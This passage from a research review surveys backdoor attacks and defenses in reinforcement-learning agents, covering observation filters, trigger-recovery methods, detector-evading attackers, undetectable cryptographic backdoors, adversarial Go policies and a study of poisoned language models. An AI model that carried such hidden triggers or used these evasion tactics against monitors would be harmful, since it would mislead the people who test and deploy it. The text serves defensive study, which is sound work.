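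Vyas and colleagues report that the challenge involved 300 agents, and they consider training that many impractical for most users. They trained each of their own agents for 60 million frames, and at that rate 300 agents would need 18 billion. Acharya and colleagues' success in unfamiliar environments therefore matters, because one collection of agents might serve for many tasks.

### Cleaning the observations

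Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to detect the backdoor at all. They filter each observation before the agent receives it. From clean observations, the defender finds the directions in which they vary most and collects these in a matrix $U$. The filter replaces each observation $s$ with $UU^\top s$, its projection onto a "safe subspace". A trigger $\delta$ at right angles to that subspace disappears:

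$$UU^\top(s+\delta) = UU^\top s$$

If a screen has three pixels and the third is always black in clean play, the filter keeps the first two and blacks out the third. It removes a trigger that lights up the third pixel but lets through one that uses an unusual combination of values in the first two.

Vyas and colleagues showed this weakness in Breakout. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen but not a trigger that looked like a missing brick. The procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent.

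Other tests on Breakout gave different results. Yuan and colleagues used the official code, tried several settings and got an average score of only 2.5 with the trigger present, worse than the undefended agent's 16.4. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues got 21.5, close to the 22.9 that the agent scored without a trigger. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the filter raised the score from 33 to 221 with the trigger but lowered it from 445 to 212 without the trigger. The results vary too much to rely on the filter without testing it on the agent it is meant to protect.

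*ORAN-DEFEND* applies the same idea to mobile networks and fully restores performance with as few as eight clean observations. Eight observations span at most eight directions, so normal conditions in that simulator must be very simple. The threat model also restricts the trigger to directions outside the safe subspace, which rules out the attack that defeated the filter in Breakout.

*Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) predicts each observation from the previous one and the agent's action. If the real observation differs too much from the prediction, the agent receives the prediction instead. When the trigger appeared in two consecutive steps, the agent kept 95% of its performance, compared with 5% without protection. The method needs about 50,000 steps of clean play.

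Neither kind of filter suits action-sequence triggers. When an opponent in Run to Goal leans to one side, the observation is accurate, so a filter that removed the lean would hide the opponent's real position from the agent.

### Explaining failures after they happen

SHINE does identify a trigger, but it uses recordings of failed games instead of searching for one. The recordings already contain a working example, so the trigger's length and the number of possible sequences matter much less. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, retraining with the recovered trigger raised the win rate from 17.9% to 48.2% in You Shall Not Pass and from 10.4% to 32.4% in Sumo. In Pong, 20 failed games and 180 successful ones were nearly as useful as five times as many. The planted trigger in the competitive games was an opponent standing still, which is easier to identify than a complicated sequence.

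Chen and colleagues report in *Plan2Cleanse* that they could not reproduce SHINE's performance on Atari games and left it out of their comparison. They had used the official code and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author. Other groups, including Yu and colleagues, report good results with SHINE. But in Yu and colleagues' table, three baseline scores for one cooperative game match those in the SHINE paper to the decimal place. They may have taken some figures from that paper, a common practice for baselines, so their table is weaker evidence than a fresh replication. SHINE's results probably depend on setup details that its paper and code don't make clear.

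### Clean records and late warnings

None of these methods searches for a trigger, and only one uses value predictions. But most need a reliable record of clean behaviour, and most can't give a warning until the attacker acts.

| Method | What the defender needs | Warning before a trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Drift score (BehaviorGuard) | Action probabilities, clean runs | Claimed, but not clearly tested |
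| Uncertainty (PolicyGuard) | Clean environment, 20,000 episodes | No |
| Neuron activity | Policy weights, clean episodes | No |
| Labelled agents | Weights, value predictions, known clean and backdoored agents | Yes |
| Safe subspace | Clean observations | No, but may block the trigger |
| Predicted observations | Clean play, single-agent task | No, but may block the trigger |
| Failure explanation (SHINE) | Policy weights, recorded failures | No |

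A contaminated record can hide a backdoor. If the backdoor was active in 5% of the supposedly clean steps in the three-action example, the standard deviations grow, and a triggered step scores 14 instead of 82. The record can also go out of date. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BehaviorGuard may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents.

Alarms are harder to act on when triggers are rare, because a larger share of them are false. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, a monitor with the error rates that Vyas and colleagues report would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one. Handing control to a person at each alarm might be acceptable for a factory robot but not for a car in traffic.

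A defender who wants to know before deployment whether an agent has a backdoor would usually still have to produce the trigger. Monitoring could speed up the search for it, because action probabilities may visibly change many steps before the reward falls. Yu and colleagues did not test their drift score for this purpose.

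## Adversarial tests and theory: when falling reward is the wrong signal

*PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* both infer a backdoor from a collapse in the agent's reward, and Chen and colleagues define a trigger as any sequence that leads to low returns. This approach can miss a backdoor that does its harm without an obvious fall in reward. It can also flag an agent that has no backdoor but collapses because its opponent behaves strangely.

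### An attacker who knows the detector

Guo and colleagues tested *PolicyCleanse* on one agent in each of their four games, against an attacker who knows how the method works and wants the triggered agent to get worse slowly. The backdoor escaped detection in all four games, but it lost more than 19.6% of its effect in each, and the agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail.

In the three games other than the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the triggered agent failed about as often as a benign agent. The attacker evaded the detector in those games mostly by sacrificing the attack's effectiveness. Guo and colleagues suggest that the attack weakened because the new failing policy is milder and because the LSTM's memory of the trigger may fade before a slow failure is complete.

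Defenders might counter the slowdown by watching for longer. The fast-failing humanoids in the BackdooRL experiments took 40 to 63 steps on average to lose, so a delay of 14% to 59% would put typical failures between 46 and 100 steps. *PolicyCleanse* stops watching after 50 idle steps. Guo and colleagues chose that number because waiting longer brought no further improvement, but their standard agents fail quickly. A defender who watched for 100 steps would probably catch many of the slower failures, but would have to simulate nearly twice as many steps per game.

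Guo and colleagues think an attacker has little reason to accept this trade-off, partly because a slow failure gives people time to notice and take control, but they concede that better attacks may exist. The test covered only four agents and one kind of evasion, so it is weak evidence either way. The attacker in this test also still wanted the agent to fail.

### Backdoors that are not meant to lose

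Many attackers in the literature want something else. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, measure success by how often the agent takes one chosen action $a^+$ when the trigger is present:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \pi^+(\delta(s), a^+)$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the backdoored policy and $\delta(s)$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added. The return appears only in a second condition, which keeps the agent's ordinary play close to that of a clean agent.

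Whether the return falls after the trigger depends on which action the trigger causes and when. In the Atari game Frogger, moving down at the wrong time can end the game immediately. In Breakout, a player can often do nothing for several steps without consequence. Rathbun and colleagues used these two actions as targets and reached a 100% success rate with both. A detector that relies on a drop in return might catch a brief trigger in Frogger and miss an equally brief one in Breakout.

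Small losses take many episodes to detect. Suppose an agent that assigns computing jobs has an average return of 1,000 per episode, with a standard deviation of 50, and its backdoor diverts ten jobs, each of which lowers the return by 1. The return falls by only 10, whereas an anomaly index of 4 would require a fall of about 200. Even with a very precise baseline, the defender would need about 100 episodes for each candidate sequence before a fall of 10 reached two standard errors. That is too many for a search that tries thousands of candidates.

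Chen and colleagues suggest scoring some other bad outcome instead of the reward, but this works only for harms the defender thinks of in advance. In the job example, the defender would have to suspect that the attacker wants to divert jobs.

A fixed target action is easier to anticipate. If the agent has only a few possible actions, the defender can take each in turn and search for a trigger that makes the agent choose it in any state. Neural Cleanse does the same with the classes of an image classifier. The agent's next action shows whether a candidate trigger works, so the defender doesn't have to wait long to find out. Falling reward is a poor signal for these backdoors, but the defender can rely on the action instead, at least when actions aren't lists of real numbers, which are too many to try.

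### Rewards during training are a separate matter

Rathbun and colleagues' paper mainly concerns the rewards that the agent receives in training. Earlier attacks planted rewards far outside the natural range. In the Atari game Qbert, natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, but two of these attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Users who train their own agents could catch such attacks by flagging every reward outside that range.

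Rathbun and colleagues' attack keeps every altered reward inside that range. It still reached a 100% success rate in five of seven environments, 93% in a network-defence task and 62% in a highway-merging task. The two earlier attacks, held to the same bounds, never exceeded 6% in the network-defence and highway-merging tasks. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that highway merging is harder to attack partly because its rewards are always positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger.

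Yu and colleagues cite Rathbun and colleagues for the claim that rewards may look normal while a backdoor is active. The claim is true of some backdoors, but the bound doesn't establish it. The bound limits the rewards that the attacker alters during training, not how far the agent's return falls after deployment. An agent with this backdoor can drive off the road and lose all of its return.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can neither see nor change the rewards. The attacker supplies only the simulator. Common robotics simulators, including MuJoCo, receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. The attack still worked in Atari and MuJoCo tasks, and it transferred to a real wheeled robot. The robot normally crossed an intersection without hitting another vehicle, but with the trigger present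 it accelerated and crashed.

A crash lowers the return, so a reward-based test could expose this backdoor if the defender presented the right trigger. Choosing where to run the test is the harder problem. *PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* both search for triggers in a simulator, and a defender who used the agent's training simulator would be relying on the attacker's software. An independent simulator avoids this if it matches the task closely enough for the agent to behave normally.

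### Clean agents that lose to strange opponents

The inference can also fail by raising a false alarm. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran a procedure much like *PolicyCleanse*'s on agents that nobody had tampered with. The opponent's reward depended only on whether it won or lost. They trained it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the agent itself.

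In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fails to get past it. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
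| Trained to exploit the runner | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see an ordinary blocker, but it recovers when it can't see the contorted one. The contorted blocker therefore wins through what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way, which is also how an action-sequence trigger works.

The damage is as large as that of a planted backdoor. The clean runner's win rate fell by 39 percentage points, from 53% to 14%, while BackdooRL's trigger lowered its victim's win rate in the same game by 33 points. A defender who looked only at win rates would therefore have more reason to suspect the clean agent. The comparison is not quite even, because the contorted blocker keeps up its behaviour for the whole game while BackdooRL's opponent only pauses.

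This kind of weakness is common but not universal. In Sumo, where a player who falls loses, the trained opponent kneels in the centre of the arena instead. One of the three agents it faced fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues found humanoid agents considerably more vulnerable than ant-shaped ones, so false alarms are probably a bigger risk for agents with more joints.

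### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their games, but much stronger agents can have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans.

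The opponent lures KataGo into leaving a large ring of its own stones open to capture. Strong human players can copy the trick without a computer, and it works on other superhuman Go programs too. More computation helps only partly, since KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined 10 million positions per move.

KataGo's network estimates the value of positions, and these estimates guide its search for each move. Since KataGo falls into the trap even after such a long search, the estimates must be badly wrong in some of the positions it examines. A defender with access to the value network might still have missed this weakness.

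*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending KataGo against the attack. The first, already used by KataGo's developers, adds positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. But after further training, which took 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, the opponent won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack.

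The second defence alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program beat the opponents from all earlier rounds, but one new opponent won 90% of games against it and another, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81%. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but the ring trick still worked. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that trains only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

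Gleave and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning protected a robot against one opponent, but a newly trained opponent still beat it, this time by physical interference. The fact that a weakness survives retraining therefore does not prove that somebody planted it.

### What separates a planted trigger from a natural weakness

Planted triggers and ordinary adversarial inputs differ in origin. A planted trigger works because an attacker trained the agent to respond to it, and the same training without the attacker would have produced an agent that ignores it. A defender who has only the finished agent can't make that comparison, so they need a difference they can observe in that agent.

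One possible way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness is to check whether the failure persists. A BackdooRL agent keeps failing after its opponent has stopped, whereas Gleave and colleagues' opponents act throughout the game. *PolicyCleanse* uses this difference in its idle phase. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, opponents that exerted no force or moved at random won less than 1% of games against clean agents, so an idle opponent by itself is unlikely to cause a false alarm there. In a penalty-shootout game from the same set, however, such opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so the idle phase would be a much poorer filter.

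Guo and colleagues base their argument on the benign agents, in which their search found no triggers. In the game You Shall Not Pass, those agents use the same type of network as the runner that Gleave and colleagues defeated, a plain one without memory. Natural weaknesses exist in that game, so the search must have missed or excluded them.

The idle phase probably excluded some of the benign agents' natural weaknesses, and the short search probably missed others. If each iteration is one game, *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent against a humanoid for about 120,000 steps, while Gleave and colleagues trained theirs for about 170 times as long. Guo and colleagues have shown that these backdoors are much easier to find than natural weaknesses, which is useful, but they haven't shown that the benign agents have no such weaknesses.

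It also creates a dilemma for the defender, because a well-hidden backdoor calls for a longer search, and a longer search is more likely to reach a natural weakness. A detector that raises no false alarms on a short budget may still raise them on a long one, especially if it calls an agent infected after a single success. Chen and colleagues' check on benign models also had a limited budget. Running each detector on clean agents with steadily growing budgets would show the budget at which false alarms begin.

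Guo and colleagues also cite the resemblance between recovered and planted triggers, but a real defender doesn't know the planted trigger. Distance from ordinary play is easy to check but proves little, because lying on the ground in a contorted position is also far from ordinary play.

The distinction may hardly matter to a user deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a robot that reliably falls over when someone lies down in front of it is unsafe whoever is to blame. But it matters a great deal for judging the supplier and for deciding whether another supplier's agent would be any better.

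### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The planted triggers discussed so far could all be found with enough trials. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this is not true of every possible trigger, given the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature shows that a message is genuine, because anyone can check it but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

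Under this assumption, a malicious supplier can turn any classifier into a backdoored version that no efficient tester can, by submitting inputs, distinguish from the original. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a tester can't find even one input on which the two versions disagree, because doing so would be as hard as forging a signature. The supplier, who holds the key, can slightly change any input to get whatever output they want.

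Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a model to approve loans. The supplier could secretly sell a service that tells applicants how to adjust the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank can test the model on any number of ordinary applications and will find nothing wrong.

In terms of random search, the fraction $p$ of inputs that set off the backdoor is minute. If a random input had one chance in $2^{128}$ of working, the tester would need on average

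$$\frac{1}{p} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

trials. But the theorem is stronger than this count suggests, since it also rules out every clever search. Near misses reveal nothing, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone to make new ones.

A second result shows that, for certain classifiers that use randomly generated features, a supplier can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and training data. This result relies on different cryptographic assumptions from the first and does not cover the usual ways of training large networks.

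The theorems concern classifiers, which take a fixed-size input and produce their output at once. Classifiers have none of the features that Guo and colleagues blame for the difficulty of detecting backdoors in agents, so worst-case hardness is not specific to reinforcement learning. A shorter trigger or a faster output would therefore not help a defender in the worst case.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't study agents. A policy that picks one of several actions from a single observation is formally a classifier, so the query-access result should apply to observation triggers. Whether it applies to action-sequence triggers is less clear, because an opponent who can only move joints in a physics simulator may not be able to produce the exact observations that such a backdoor requires.

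The same methods also yield a backdoored classifier that misclassifies a close neighbour of every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a classifier with no such neighbours. In the worst case, therefore, no efficient general test can certify an untrusted classifier as robust, even if the test doesn't have to determine whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally.

### What training on poisoned data can hide

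Unlike cryptographic backdoors, the ones researchers have planted in agents respond to approximate triggers, and random moves sometimes set them off. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers an explanation for this difference when the attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training examples.

Kaneko considers the hidden rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If an attacker can install this rule in a network by training it on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's network can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

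Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form that depended on a secret. As the number of examples grew, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together for the easier rule, but both stayed at chance for the cryptographically hard one.

BackdooRL agents learn by copying recorded actions, which serve as labels, so the argument plausibly extends to them. If it does, such an agent could not learn to respond only to a cryptographic trigger. It could still learn a fairly specific trigger, though the argument doesn't establish how specific. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or write an if-statement into the agent's program.

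The defender's side of the argument is harder to use because it assumes full access to the model and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Someone who has downloaded a single policy and seen no failures has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. *PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* try to find a first trigger.

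### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If some backdoors are undetectable, a defender might try to remove them without first checking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method grew out of an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

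$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

For $3 + 4$ with $u = 6$, the inner sums are 9 and 8, which add up to the correct answer, 7 modulo 10. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most about 39%, since $1 - 0.85^3 = 0.39$. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The user queries the program on random inputs and never asks for $3 + 4$ directly. The program has to be mostly right on random inputs to pass ordinary tests, so an attacker who had corrupted only that one sum would gain nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to several kinds of machine-learning task, using methods that need only query access.

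The method works only when the true answers have a known structure, as in addition or tasks whose correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has such a formula for the right joint movements in Run to Goal, and the paper doesn't cover agents. Adding random noise to the input and averaging the outputs requires no formula, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs on all inputs near the one they plan to use.

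Some defences for agents follow the same principle without the guarantee. The safe-subspace filter of Bharti and co-authors, for example, alters every observation, whether or not it contains a trigger. Its mixed results in Breakout show how much its success depends on its structural assumptions.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors also suggests checking the training instead of the result. A supplier could prove that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data, with random numbers that the client supplied or verified. This would suit a client who rents computing power to train a standard agent. It is much harder when the client relies on the supplier's expertise, as most people who download a finished policy do, because there is then no agreed program to check against.
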